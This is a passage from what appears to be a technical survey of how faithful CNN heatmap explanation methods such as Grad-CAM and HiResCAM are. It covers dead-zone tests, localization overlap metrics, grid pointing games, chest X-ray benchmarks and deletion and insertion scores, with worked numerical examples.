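The network still classified images reasonably well. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask, and its top-5 accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 90.4%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the center.

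A heatmap can falsely highlight the dead zone only if something there activates the filters. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore made two sets of 100 images, each image showing one animal in the dead zone and another of the same kind above it. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. The joins are obvious, so for the second set, STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal on top of another, then cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the dead zone.

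They scored each enlarged heatmap $\Lambda$ by comparing the dead zone with the whole map:

$$\mu(\Lambda)=\frac{\lVert\Lambda_{\text{dead}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\Lambda\rVert_2}.$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared values, so the result, even when multiplied by 100, differs from the percentage of heat in the dead zone. An evenly bright map would score 49, although only 24% of its heat would be in the dead zone.

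The running example is a tiny network of this kind, because its head's weights for the bottom row are all zero. Its Grad-CAM heatmap has values of 1 and 0.5 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. The bottom row has 40% of the total heat, but the score is 67 because squaring gives bright cells more influence.

The table shows the average scores, with the spread after the ± sign. Lower is better.

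| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

Every method except HiResCAM put heat in the dead zone. The results were similar on both sets, so the visible joins in STACK-MIX don't explain them. Given the spread and the small number of images, the differences between Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM are too small to rank them confidently. Grad-CAM++ did clearly worse than these four. One likely reason is that it drops negative gradients, so no channel can have a negative weight and cancel false heat from another.

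Score-CAM's weights offer some protection against marking unused regions. If a channel is active only in the dead zone, its mask leaves visible only pixels the network can't use, so the masked image gets a low score and the channel gets almost no weight. But a channel that responds to both animals can get a large weight because of the upper one, and Score-CAM then highlights the lower one too. This is how it marked the unused cell in the running example.

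Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that give the highest class score when the network is given only the highlighted parts of the image. Adding heat in the dead zone does not change that score, so the search does not penalize it. Eigen-CAM maps the main pattern that the feature maps share and ignores the class scores, so it cannot detect the dead zone. Its average was slightly worse than that of an evenly bright map.

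### Why the fault is present before training

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight unused regions in a simple network that has not been trained. The network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, followed by ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and a single linear layer. The feature maps have $h\times w$ positions, and pooling reduces them to a grid of $h'\times w'$, where $h'$ is even. The theorem assumes that:

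- the linear layer's weights are zero for the lower half of the pooled grid
- all its other weights, and all the filter values, are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$
- there are more than 20 filters.

Write $m_{xy}$ for the patch of the image that the filters see at position $(x,y)$, and $L(x,y)$ for the Grad-CAM map after ReLU. The expected heat then satisfies

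$$\mathbb{E}[L(x,y)]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m_{xy}\rVert_2 .$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black, even in the half of the image that the linear layer ignores.

The proof starts from the channel weights. Each one is an average of gradients, which here depend only on the random weights for the upper half. The channel weight is therefore also random, with a mean of zero and a variance of $(\tau/hw)^2\,h'w'/2$. Grad-CAM multiplies it by the channel's activation at every position, including those in the lower half. For a given set of filters, the sum over channels at $(x,y)$ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance

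$$\left(\frac{\tau}{hw}\right)^2\frac{h'w'}{2}\sum_k f_k(x,y)^2 .$$

This sum is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average after ReLU is above zero wherever any filter is active.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the final formula using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean. They show that the sum of squared activations is at least half its expected value with probability at least $1-20/V$. The formula requires more than 20 filters only because this estimate is rough. The expected heat is positive with any number of filters, as long as the patch isn't black.

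In any one random network, an active cell in the unused half has an even chance of being blank, so the theorem doesn't mean that every unused region lights up. But the variance depends only on the activations at that position, not on whether the linear layer uses them. Before training, a patch in the unused half therefore has the same expected Grad-CAM heat as an identical patch in the used half.

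An untrained network has no real predictions to explain, so the theorem alone is weak evidence about heatmaps in practice. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point to research showing that, under certain conditions, networks stay close to their starting weights during training. The trained VGG is stronger evidence because it shows the same fault without the assumption that weights stay close to their starting values.

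### What HiResCAM's zero means

HiResCAM's perfect score follows from the design of the test, because HiResCAM leaves a cell blank whenever the first fully connected layer ignores it, however many layers follow. Write $u_j$ for the value of unit $j$ in that layer before ReLU and $w_{j,k}(x,y)$ for the weight connecting it to channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}=\sum_j\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial u_j}\,w_{j,k}(x,y).$$

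If all the weights for a position are zero, the gradient there is zero too. Grad-CAM averages the zeros from the lower 126 cells with the gradients from the upper 70 and applies the average to all 196.

HiResCAM has the opposite fault. Its map is blank from pixel row 89 down, 61% of the image, although the dead zone does not begin until row 171.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' metric does not detect this error because it measures only heat inside the dead zone. A map with a single bright cell at the top of the image would also score 0, regardless of what the network used. The test can therefore show that a method marks unused regions, but not that it finds all the used ones.

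### Networks without a mask

Draelos and Carin measured Grad-CAM's error in unmasked networks, their variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with unpooled linear heads. They calculated the Euclidean distance between each heatmap and the cells' true contributions to the class score, then averaged it over the PASCAL VOC validation images for each class. The table gives Grad-CAM's results for 8 of the 20 classes.

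| Class | DenseNet-121 variant | ResNet-34 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2.80 | 3.03 |
| Bird | 2.76 | 2.69 |
| Cat | 2.24 | 2.34 |
| Dog | 1.47 | 2.57 |
| Train | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| Person | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Sofa | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Potted plant | 0.70 | 0.64 |

HiResCAM's distance is 0 for every class because, on a network with a linear head, its map equals the true contributions by definition. The experiment therefore tests only Grad-CAM.

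The size of Grad-CAM's error is hard to interpret because one large difference and many small ones can give the same distance. In the running example, the finished Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps are exactly 1 apart, entirely because of the unused cell. In a larger grid, a distance of 1 could come from differences in every cell that are too small for a reader to notice.

Draelos and Carin also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet for 250 pairs of image and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of the answers said that Grad-CAM's area was bigger and 14% said that HiResCAM's was. For potted plants, the figures were 22% and 68%. Draelos and Carin traced one image channel by channel and found that Grad-CAM gave too much weight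 to channels that happened to cover more of the object. People who choose a map by eye would therefore often prefer the less accurate one because it looks more sensible.

In medical images, the same fault can make a heatmap highlight the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin show two examples from AxialNet, a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. Both abnormalities were in the lungs, and HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for the same network and scans. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject a sound network or look for a shortcut that doesn't exist.

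These are two selected examples, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. The lungs are also where a doctor would look, which makes HiResCAM's map more plausible but not more faithful. Setting the activations over the heart to zero and checking whether the score changes would be a more direct test.

### Whether masked networks are too artificial

The dead-zone results might not apply to ordinary networks. A deployed classifier would not have almost two thirds of the weights in its first fully connected layer fixed at zero, and few real images have a second animal exactly where the network can't use it.

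Taimeskhanov and colleagues contrast their dead-zone study with earlier work in which researchers deliberately made a network's Grad-CAM maps unreliable by fine-tuning it. The mask in the dead-zone study was not designed to trick Grad-CAM. Apart from the fixed zeros, the network was trained in the usual way, and the fault still appeared.

The mask also exaggerates a property that many ordinary networks already have. An unmodified VGG-16 has separate weights for each position, so averaging its gradients loses information. Usually nobody knows which cells a network ignores, but fixing some weights at zero makes this known, so the error can be measured. In Draelos and Carin's results on PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM differed from the true contributions even though the networks had no mask.

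However, the size of the error does not carry over to ordinary networks. The score of 22.7 comes from one network with nine of its 14 rows cut off, tested on images with an animal deliberately placed in the cut-off area. In an ordinary VGG, most cells probably have some effect on the score, so misplaced heat would be a matter of degree. The study covered only 200 images, and the researchers hope to add more. Other researchers have applied the same idea to grids of several images, disconnecting some of the cells from the class score.

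The results apply to networks with unpooled heads, but not to a standard ResNet or DenseNet mapped just before its pooling layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues argue that their theorem is relevant to modern networks because a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet pools its feature maps before that layer, so its head can't use the upper half of the grid without also using the lower half.

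Someone with an ordinary network can check a suspicious highlight without building a mask, by setting the activations in the highlighted cells to zero and rerunning the layers that follow. The change in the class score shows how much the score depends on those cells. If the score doesn't change, other cells may carry the same evidence, so it helps to separately zero everything except the highlighted cells and see whether they support the class on their own.

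## Scoring a heatmap by where it falls in the image

Many image datasets already include boxes or outlines around the objects, so researchers more often test a heatmap by checking how well it overlaps them than by building a masked network. The resulting scores measure localization, and they are evidence of faithfulness only if the network relied on the whole object and nothing else.

### Four ways to compare a heatmap with an annotation

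Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two regions share, divided by the total area that they cover. Because a heatmap is not a region, the scorer first picks a threshold and keeps every pixel above it. If $H$ is the kept region and $G$ the annotated object,

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap G|}{|H\cup G|}.$$

The score is 1 when the regions coincide. It falls when the heatmap misses part of the object or extends into the background.

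Suppose the object in the running example fills the top-left and bottom-right cells. Grad-CAM's heatmap has values of 1 and 0.5 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. A threshold of 0.2 keeps three cells, two of them on the object, so the IoU is 2/3. A threshold of 0.6 keeps only the two object cells and raises the IoU to 1. Some researchers set the threshold at a fixed share of the maximum, and others set it wherever the method scores best. Eshghi and colleagues therefore compare published scores only where the papers followed the same protocol or a clearly labeled one.

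Box localization error, which comes from the ImageNet challenge, scores the classifier along with the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the pixels above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. An image counts as correct only if the network predicts the right class and the box has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. The top-5 version allows five predicted classes, each with its own box. Boxes don't capture an object's shape. In the running example, a box that encloses two opposite corners has to cover all four cells. Grad-CAM's box also covers all four, so its overlap is perfect even though it includes the blank bottom-left cell.

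The pointing game counts a hit if the heatmap's hottest pixel lies on the object, and the score is the share of hits over many images. This avoids choosing a threshold but ignores the rest of the map. A method that always put its peak in the center of the image would do well on photographs with a large, centered subject.

The energy version of the pointing game measures how much of the heat lies on the object:

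$$\text{energy share}=\frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in G}L_c(x,y)}{\sum_{(x,y)}L_c(x,y)}.$$

Grad-CAM's heatmap has 2 of its 2.5 units of heat on the object, a share of 0.80. This score also needs no threshold, but it depends on the heatmap's contrast. Squaring every value would raise the share to 0.89 without changing how the cells rank from hottest to coolest.

### The original localization results

When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2016, they compared its box errors with those of earlier methods on the ImageNet validation set. The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of correctly classified images that also got a correct box.

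| Method | Top-1 localization error | Top-1 classification error | Correct boxes among correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 30.38% | 62% |
| Original class activation map | 57.20% | 33.40% | 64% |
| Pixel gradients | 61.12% | 30.38% | 56% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 30.38% | 42% |

(The error of 59.65% given earlier for Grad-CAM came from a single crop of each image, while these results use ten.)

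Grad-CAM had a slightly lower top-1 localization error than the original class activation map, but only because its network classified more images correctly. The original method needs a pooled head, and rebuilding VGG-16 with one made it a weaker classifier. Among the images each network classified correctly, the original method's boxes were slightly better. Its top-5 localization error was also lower, at 45.14% compared with 46.41% for Grad-CAM. The result therefore supports using Grad-CAM for leaving the classifier unchanged rather than for locating objects better.

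An early version of the Grad-CAM paper also tested methods with a modified pointing game that used the network's top five predictions for each image. A method could reject a prediction if the map for that class was faint everywhere, and rejecting a class that was absent from the image counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP scored 60.30%.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the energy version along with its new method. Wang and colleagues used 500 ImageNet validation images that had one box for the target class, excluding those in which the object filled more than half of the frame. On a VGG-16, 63.7% of Score-CAM's heat fell inside the box, compared with 49.3% for Grad-CAM++, 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for RISE. They took this as a sign that Score-CAM's maps contain less noise.

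An evenly bright map would score the average share of the image that the boxes cover, which could be as high as 50%. Wang and colleagues did not report that baseline, so it is hard to know whether Grad-CAM's 48.1% is much better than chance. Score-CAM's lead may also come partly from higher contrast, because its softmax suppresses all but the highest-scoring channels. In the running example, this dims the top-right cell to 0.02 and gives Score-CAM an energy share of 0.99. But that cell supplies a third of the class score, so nearly erasing it makes the map less faithful.

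### How the less faithful map can win

In the running example, HiResCAM's heatmap has values of 1 and 0.5 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row, which match what each cell adds to the score. The table compares this heatmap with Grad-CAM's for two possible positions of the object.

| Score | Object top left and bottom right: Grad-CAM | Object top left and bottom right: HiResCAM | Object across the top row: Grad-CAM | Object across the top row: HiResCAM |
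|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU at the best threshold | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit | Tie between a hit and a miss | Hit |
| Energy share | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

When the object occupies the top-left and bottom-right cells, Grad-CAM scores higher than HiResCAM on IoU and energy share because it marks the bottom-right cell, which is part of the object but has no effect on the class score. HiResCAM puts some of its heat on the top-right cell, which lowers its scores even though the network used that background cell.

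Moving the outline to the top row reverses the ranking, although the network, the activations and both heatmaps stay the same. The scores change, but each heatmap is as faithful to the network as it was before.

The pointing game does not distinguish the two methods in the first case because it scores only the location of each heatmap's peak. Both peaks are on the object, even though the network does not use one of Grad-CAM's two equally hot cells.

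### Overlap and human judgment on PASCAL VOC

Draelos and Carin found the same reversal in trained networks. They measured the IoU between heatmaps and object outlines on the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation set, using their unpooled variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, on which HiResCAM is exact and Grad-CAM is not. To be fair to both methods, they tried thresholds from 0.02 to 0.98 and kept the best one for each combination of method, class and network. The table gives the mean IoU, as a percentage, for 7 of the 20 classes and for all images.

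| Class | ResNet-34 variant: Grad-CAM | ResNet-34 variant: HiResCAM | DenseNet-121 variant: Grad-CAM | DenseNet-121 variant: HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 36.0 | 36.0 | 30.6 | 35.5 |
| Bird | 29.4 | 30.9 | 25.4 | 31.4 |
| Dog | 38.0 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 38.4 |
| Train | 41.5 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 34.1 |
| Person | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| Potted plant | 19.5 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 14.8 |
| Sofa | 36.3 | 28.3 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
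| Overall | 31.8 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 28.9 |

Grad-CAM scored higher overall on both networks, but only by half a point on the DenseNet variant, where HiResCAM did better on 9 of the 20 classes. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM scores higher because it spreads heat beyond what the network used. Classifiers often rely on a small, distinctive part of an object, so a map that spreads outward from that part tends to cover more of the object.

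The IoU scores do not track the size of Grad-CAM's errors. Its maps were furthest from the true contributions for airplanes and birds, yet it had no lead on either class. Its largest lead was on sofas, where its maps were among the closest to the true contributions. Misplaced heat can raise or lower the IoU, depending on whether it happens to land on more of the object.

Crowd workers' judgments of the two methods' maps from the ResNet variant agree with this result. Five people answered each of the three questions about each of the 250 pairs, without knowing which method had made which map. They chose Grad-CAM's highlight more often than HiResCAM's as the smoother one for all 20 classes, as the one more focused on the named object for 18, and as the bigger one for 16. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%.

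The question about focus asks people to estimate overlap by eye, so it has the same flaw as IoU, and their estimates are not very reliable. For trains, 62% of answers favored Grad-CAM's focus and 16% favored HiResCAM's, yet HiResCAM had the higher measured IoU on that network. For buses it was the other way around. The results for single classes are noisy because there were about 12 pairs per class on average, but the overall preference for Grad-CAM is clear.

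### What overlap is good for

Draelos and Carin's objection to overlap as a test of faithfulness applies to IoU. If the network uses a shortcut, a faithful heatmap gets a low IoU, and the scorer wrongly blames the explanation method. These are the cases where people most need a faithful method.

Overlap is still the right measure when the goal is to find objects. In weakly supervised segmentation, researchers train a network using only image labels and then try to recover each object's outline from the network's heatmaps. A heatmap is more useful for this task if it also covers parts of the object that the network didn't use, and Draelos and Carin accept that Grad-CAM may be the better starting point.

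They also allow overlap with the object to be used as evidence about the network instead of the heatmap, if a proof guarantees that the heatmap is faithful. They interpret the low IoUs of their own networks as a sign that the networks relied partly on backgrounds or other objects.

IoU alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a network that recognized dogs purely by their faces would also have a low IoU. The face is only a small part of the dog's outline. Energy share separates the two cases. If the object fills two cells and the network uses only one of them, the IoU is 0.5 but the energy share is 1. Heat outside the object lowers both scores. A better check for reliance on the background is therefore to report how much of a faithful map's heat falls outside the object.

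### Grids of images

A network can legitimately use what surrounds an object, so a heatmap can be faithful and still fall outside the object's outline. One remedy is to arrange several unrelated photographs in a grid and check whether the heatmap for a class falls on the photograph containing that class, so that the water around a boat counts as part of the correct region.

This is the grid pointing game. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, played it with 2×2 grids of ImageNet photographs from four different classes. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each one contained strong evidence for its own class and probably little for the others. For the class of photograph $i$, the score is the share of positive heat inside that photograph:

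$$\text{grid score}_i=\frac{h_i}{h_1+h_2+\cdots+h_{n^2}},$$

where $h_i$ is the total positive heat in photograph $i$ and the grid has $n\times n$ photographs. This is the energy share with a whole photograph in place of the object. An evenly bright map scores 1/4 on a 2×2 grid.

The network processes the whole grid and pools its evidence into one score per class, so every photograph can affect the score for every class. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners. The network classified each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid, the second dog's features affected the score for the first dog's breed. A heatmap that marks both dogs loses points, although it may be correct. Rao and colleagues concluded that many heatmaps that appear to fail the grid pointing game may accurately show what the network used.

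### Disconnecting the photographs

To remove this ambiguity, Rao and colleagues designed a test called DiFull, which passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each grid position its own classification head, which pools features only from the photograph in that position. The score for the top-left photograph then cannot depend on the other three, so any heat on them is an error.

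DiFull works like the dead-zone network, with three quarters of the grid as the dead zone for each score. But because the photographs never mix, the features and pixels that a score can use cover the same part of the grid. In the dead-zone network, pixels in a region that HiResCAM left blank could still affect the prediction. Hiding the other photographs instead of disconnecting them would be less reliable, because a patch of blank pixels can still influence a network through its shape and position (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*).

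Rao and colleagues also repeat the top-left photograph's class in the bottom-right photograph, which the top-left head cannot use. This tests whether a method puts heat on the second photograph anyway. In the running example, suppose each cell is a photograph and the top-left and bottom-right ones both show a train. Channel $A_1$ has an activation of 4 in each, but the top-left head has a weight of 2 for the top-left cell and zero for the others. Grad-CAM's average gradient is 0.5, so both trains get a heat of 2 and the score is 0.5. HiResCAM gives 8 to the top-left train and 0 to the other, for a score of 1.

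Grad-CAM would also score 1 if the bottom-right photograph did not activate the channel at all. A grid of four different classes can therefore hide the fault, because the channels that one class activates may be inactive in the other photographs. The same applies to other methods with one weight per channel, including Score-CAM.

The measurements match this example. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM scored worse on DiFull than on the grid pointing game because they marked both copies of the repeated class. When Rao and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps for the top-left photograph over many grids, the heat concentrated in the top-left and bottom-right corners. LayerCAM did not have this problem because it keeps a separate gradient for each position.

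These results do not mean that Grad-CAM has the same fault on an ordinary ResNet, which pools over the whole image. In that network, both trains would raise the class score, so a faithful map should mark both. DiFull replaces this pooling with a separate head for each photograph, which makes the gradients differ between positions.

DiPart is a less artificial version in which the network processes the whole grid at once, as it normally would, but each head still pools only the features at its own photograph's position. Features near the borders draw on neighboring photographs, so some information can leak across. Rao and colleagues found similar results on DiFull and DiPart, so DiFull's complete separation of the photographs does not explain the failures. Neither test can measure how accurately a method distributes heat within the correct photograph, because nobody knows which parts of it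 the network used.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

People usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and gradient methods to the image itself. Grad-CAM's task is then easier because it explains only the end of the network. Rao and colleagues therefore tested every method at the image, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. Their 2022 study reports results for VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and their 2023 study extends the comparison to seven networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

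The layer often mattered more than the method. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM localized poorly except near the last layer. Input × Gradient, which Draelos and Carin call Gradient × Input, also localized poorly when applied to the image itself, but it improved steadily in later layers. At the last convolutional layer, it did about as well as Grad-CAM in the grid pointing game and was nearly perfect on DiFull, with small losses where enlarging the map spread heat across the borders.

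At that layer, Input × Gradient can replace HiResCAM. Both multiply each activation by its own gradient and sum the products over the channels, so their maps are identical as long as the code takes gradients of the class score and removes negative values only after the sum. Rao and colleagues note that an earlier paper had proposed the same calculation under the name DetGrad-CAM. LayerCAM drops negative gradients before multiplying, so it is not a substitute.

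Input × Gradient's results therefore also apply to HiResCAM, but they add less information than they seem to, because success on DiFull follows from the design, as in the dead-zone test. Agreement with Grad-CAM in the grid pointing game is also expected when the heatmaps are computed just before a ResNet's pooling layer.

The experiments also suggest that blurring alone can improve a localization score. Rao and colleagues smoothed the maps from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. On the VGG networks, with a smoothing window 257 pixels wide, maps computed at the input pixels scored better than Grad-CAM maps from the last layer. Smoothing also improved Input × Gradient on VGG networks, but not on ResNets or on a VGG with batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network. The smoothed maps scored slightly worse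 on DiFull because smoothing spread some heat into photographs that could not have affected the output being explained.

A method can also score well by favoring positive evidence, because the grid score ignores negative heat. In the 2023 study, layer-wise relevance propagation scored very well at all layers using a rule that passes back only positive contributions in most layers, but its results depended heavily on the choice of rule.

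### Comparisons with radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers often compare heatmaps with outlines drawn by experts. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on networks trained to recognize ten findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group outlined the same findings to show how closely one expert can be expected to match another.

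Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but still did worse than the second group of radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 26.6% lower than theirs and its hit rate (the score in the pointing game) was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower. For consolidation, a clouding of the lung, its IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. The comparison with radiologists is valuable because a low IoU can simply mean that experts disagree on where a finding ends.

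IoU and hit rate can also give conflicting results for a single image. In one of Saporta and colleagues' examples, a heatmap for fluid around the lungs had an IoU of only 0.078, but its hottest pixel was inside the outline.

The results for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, show why a low score is hard to interpret. The networks detected these devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357. The heatmap's coarse grid may be part of the reason. A tube 4 pixels wide that runs straight through a cell of 32×32 pixels fills an eighth of it, so a heatmap that lit up exactly the cells containing the tube would have an IoU of 0.125.

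Saporta and colleagues caution that poor localization could come from either the network or the heatmap method. A standard DenseNet-121 has a pooled head, so gradient averaging is not the cause if the maps are taken from just before the pooling. In that case, more likely causes are the heatmap's coarse grid, grid cells that draw on a wide area of the image, and networks that use evidence outside the outlines.

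*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) used the same expert outlines to test a network that avoids one of these problems. The network cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches, classifies each patch separately and averages the scores. Each patch's score is exactly its contribution to the result and depends only on the pixels inside it. The network classified about as well as a conventional one (AUC 0.907 versus 0.908). Its mean hit rate was 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the conventional network.

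This comparison is between explanations of two different networks. A network that cannot combine evidence from different patches may rely on different features, and those may lie inside the outlines more often. The patch scores are faithful by construction, but with an average hit rate of 0.485, their hottest point still missed the outline more than half the time. The misses therefore reflect how this network distributes its evidence, and some of that evidence may be a shortcut. Wienholt and colleagues say that a map which outlines a finding correctly is still a poor explanation if the network based its decision on something else.

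Other medical studies still use overlap to test the explanation. *ReViT-RF*, a study of lung tumors in CT scans, uses IoU and the pointing game to assess how reliable its Grad-CAM heatmaps are. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports a mean IoU of 0.08 between Grad-CAM heatmaps and lesions outlined by experts. It describes this as partial but clinically relevant localization, and takes well-placed highlights in example images as evidence that the network learned real signs of disease. If the two regions were the same size, an IoU of 0.08 would mean that about 15% of each lay inside the other. Such low overlap could mean that the network uses the lesions but the heatmaps fail to show it, or that the heatmaps accurately show the network using something else.

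## Scoring a heatmap by deleting and restoring pixels

When a heatmap barely overlaps an annotated object, the cause may be the heatmap or the network. Deletion and insertion scores avoid this ambiguity because they don't use annotations. They measure how the network responds to changes in the pixels that the heatmap marks as important. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced both scores, along with the masking method of the same name.

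### The two procedures

In their *Supplementary material for "RISE"*, Petsiuk and colleagues set out the deletion procedure:

1. Run the network on the original image and record the probability of the class.
2. Rank the pixels from brightest to dimmest on the heatmap.
3. Set the next batch of pixels to zero, run the network again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
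5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

If the heatmap's brightest pixels matter, deleting them makes the probability drop early and leaves a small area under the probability curve, so a lower deletion score is better. The insertion test, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels, starting with those brightest in the heatmap. A higher insertion score is better because the probability recovers earlier.

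Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and each needs one run of the network per step. Changing 5% of the pixels at a time takes 21 runs, including the one on the starting image. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that studies usually change every pixel, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Scores from these shortened curves are not comparable with scores from full ones.

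A score means little without a control that changes the pixels in random order. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores on 2,000 ImageNet images for four networks. A random baseline scored between 0.115 and 0.233, while RISE scored between 0.439 and 0.546. On a sign-language network described below, random order scored 0.605. An insertion score of 0.5 would be well above random on the ImageNet networks but below random on the sign-language one.

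### Deletion on the running example

For the running example, treat each cell as a pixel and delete it by setting its activations to zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, use the class score divided by 12 instead of the probability, so the curve starts at 1. If $h_i$ is the value after $i$ of the $N$ cells are gone, the trapezoid rule gives the area as

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{h_0}{2}+h_1+\cdots+h_{N-1}+\frac{h_N}{2}\right).$$

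HiResCAM ranks the top-left cell first and the top-right cell second. Removing the first lowers the score from 12 to 4, and then removing the second lowers it to 0. The area is (0.5 + 0.33)/4, or 0.21. Grad-CAM's two hottest cells are tied, so its result depends on which one is removed first.

| Order of removal | Start | 1 cell gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | 4 gone | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
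| HiResCAM | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM, top-left cell first | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM, unused cell first | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Random order, on average | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

HiResCAM's score is the lowest possible here because the cells' contributions are additive and deleting cells in its order removes the largest first. Grad-CAM's score is either fairly good or close to random, depending on how the code breaks the tie.

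Ties also occur in real heatmaps. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) kept the brightest 20% of pixels in each heatmap of a colonoscopy image. In 1,233 of 6,000 maps, pixels at the cutoff were tied.

The deletion score depends only on the order of the cells, not their brightness. Score-CAM nearly erases the top-right cell, but it ranks the cells in the same order as Grad-CAM, so it has the same two possible scores. Grad-CAM++ wrongly ranks the top-right cell first, yet it also scores 0.29 or 0.46, depending on how the code breaks its tie, so the deletion score doesn't distinguish the three methods' errors.

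Using the probability instead of the class score would also change the result. With a sigmoid output, removing the top-left cell cuts the score by two thirds but lowers the probability only from 0.99999 to 0.98. HiResCAM would then score 0.68, and Grad-CAM would score 0.80 or 0.81. The tie would hardly matter, because a confident network's probability stays high until most of the evidence is gone.

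### When the evidence appears more than once

In the running example, the insertion score is always 1 minus the deletion score, so HiResCAM gets 0.79. But the two scores give different information when an image contains redundant evidence.

Suppose either of two cells in a four-cell grid is enough for the full class score, and the other two cells do nothing. A map that ranks the two useful cells first gets a deletion score of 0.375, where lower is better. A map that ranks one of them first and the other last gets 0.875, because the class score doesn't fall until the last step. Both maps get 0.875 on insertion, the best possible result, because restoring the first cell brings back the full class score. A map that marks only one copy of the evidence can therefore get a good insertion score but not a good deletion score.

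*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because the first images in the test, which matter most, are close to the original, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image that is far from it. *Look at the Variance!* prefers deletion for a similar reason. Both papers propose methods that lose to RISE on insertion, so this preference favors their own methods, but their argument about the starting image is sound. *Making Sense of Dependence* also found that its method did better on deletion when its maps were sharper and better on insertion when they were more spread out.

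Insertion can also give a low score to a method that directly measures the network's response. In *Look at the Variance!*, occlusion maps scored below the random baseline on three of the four networks. Covering a patch may lower the prediction even if the network can't recognize the object from that patch alone on a blank background.

### Missing evidence or a damaged image

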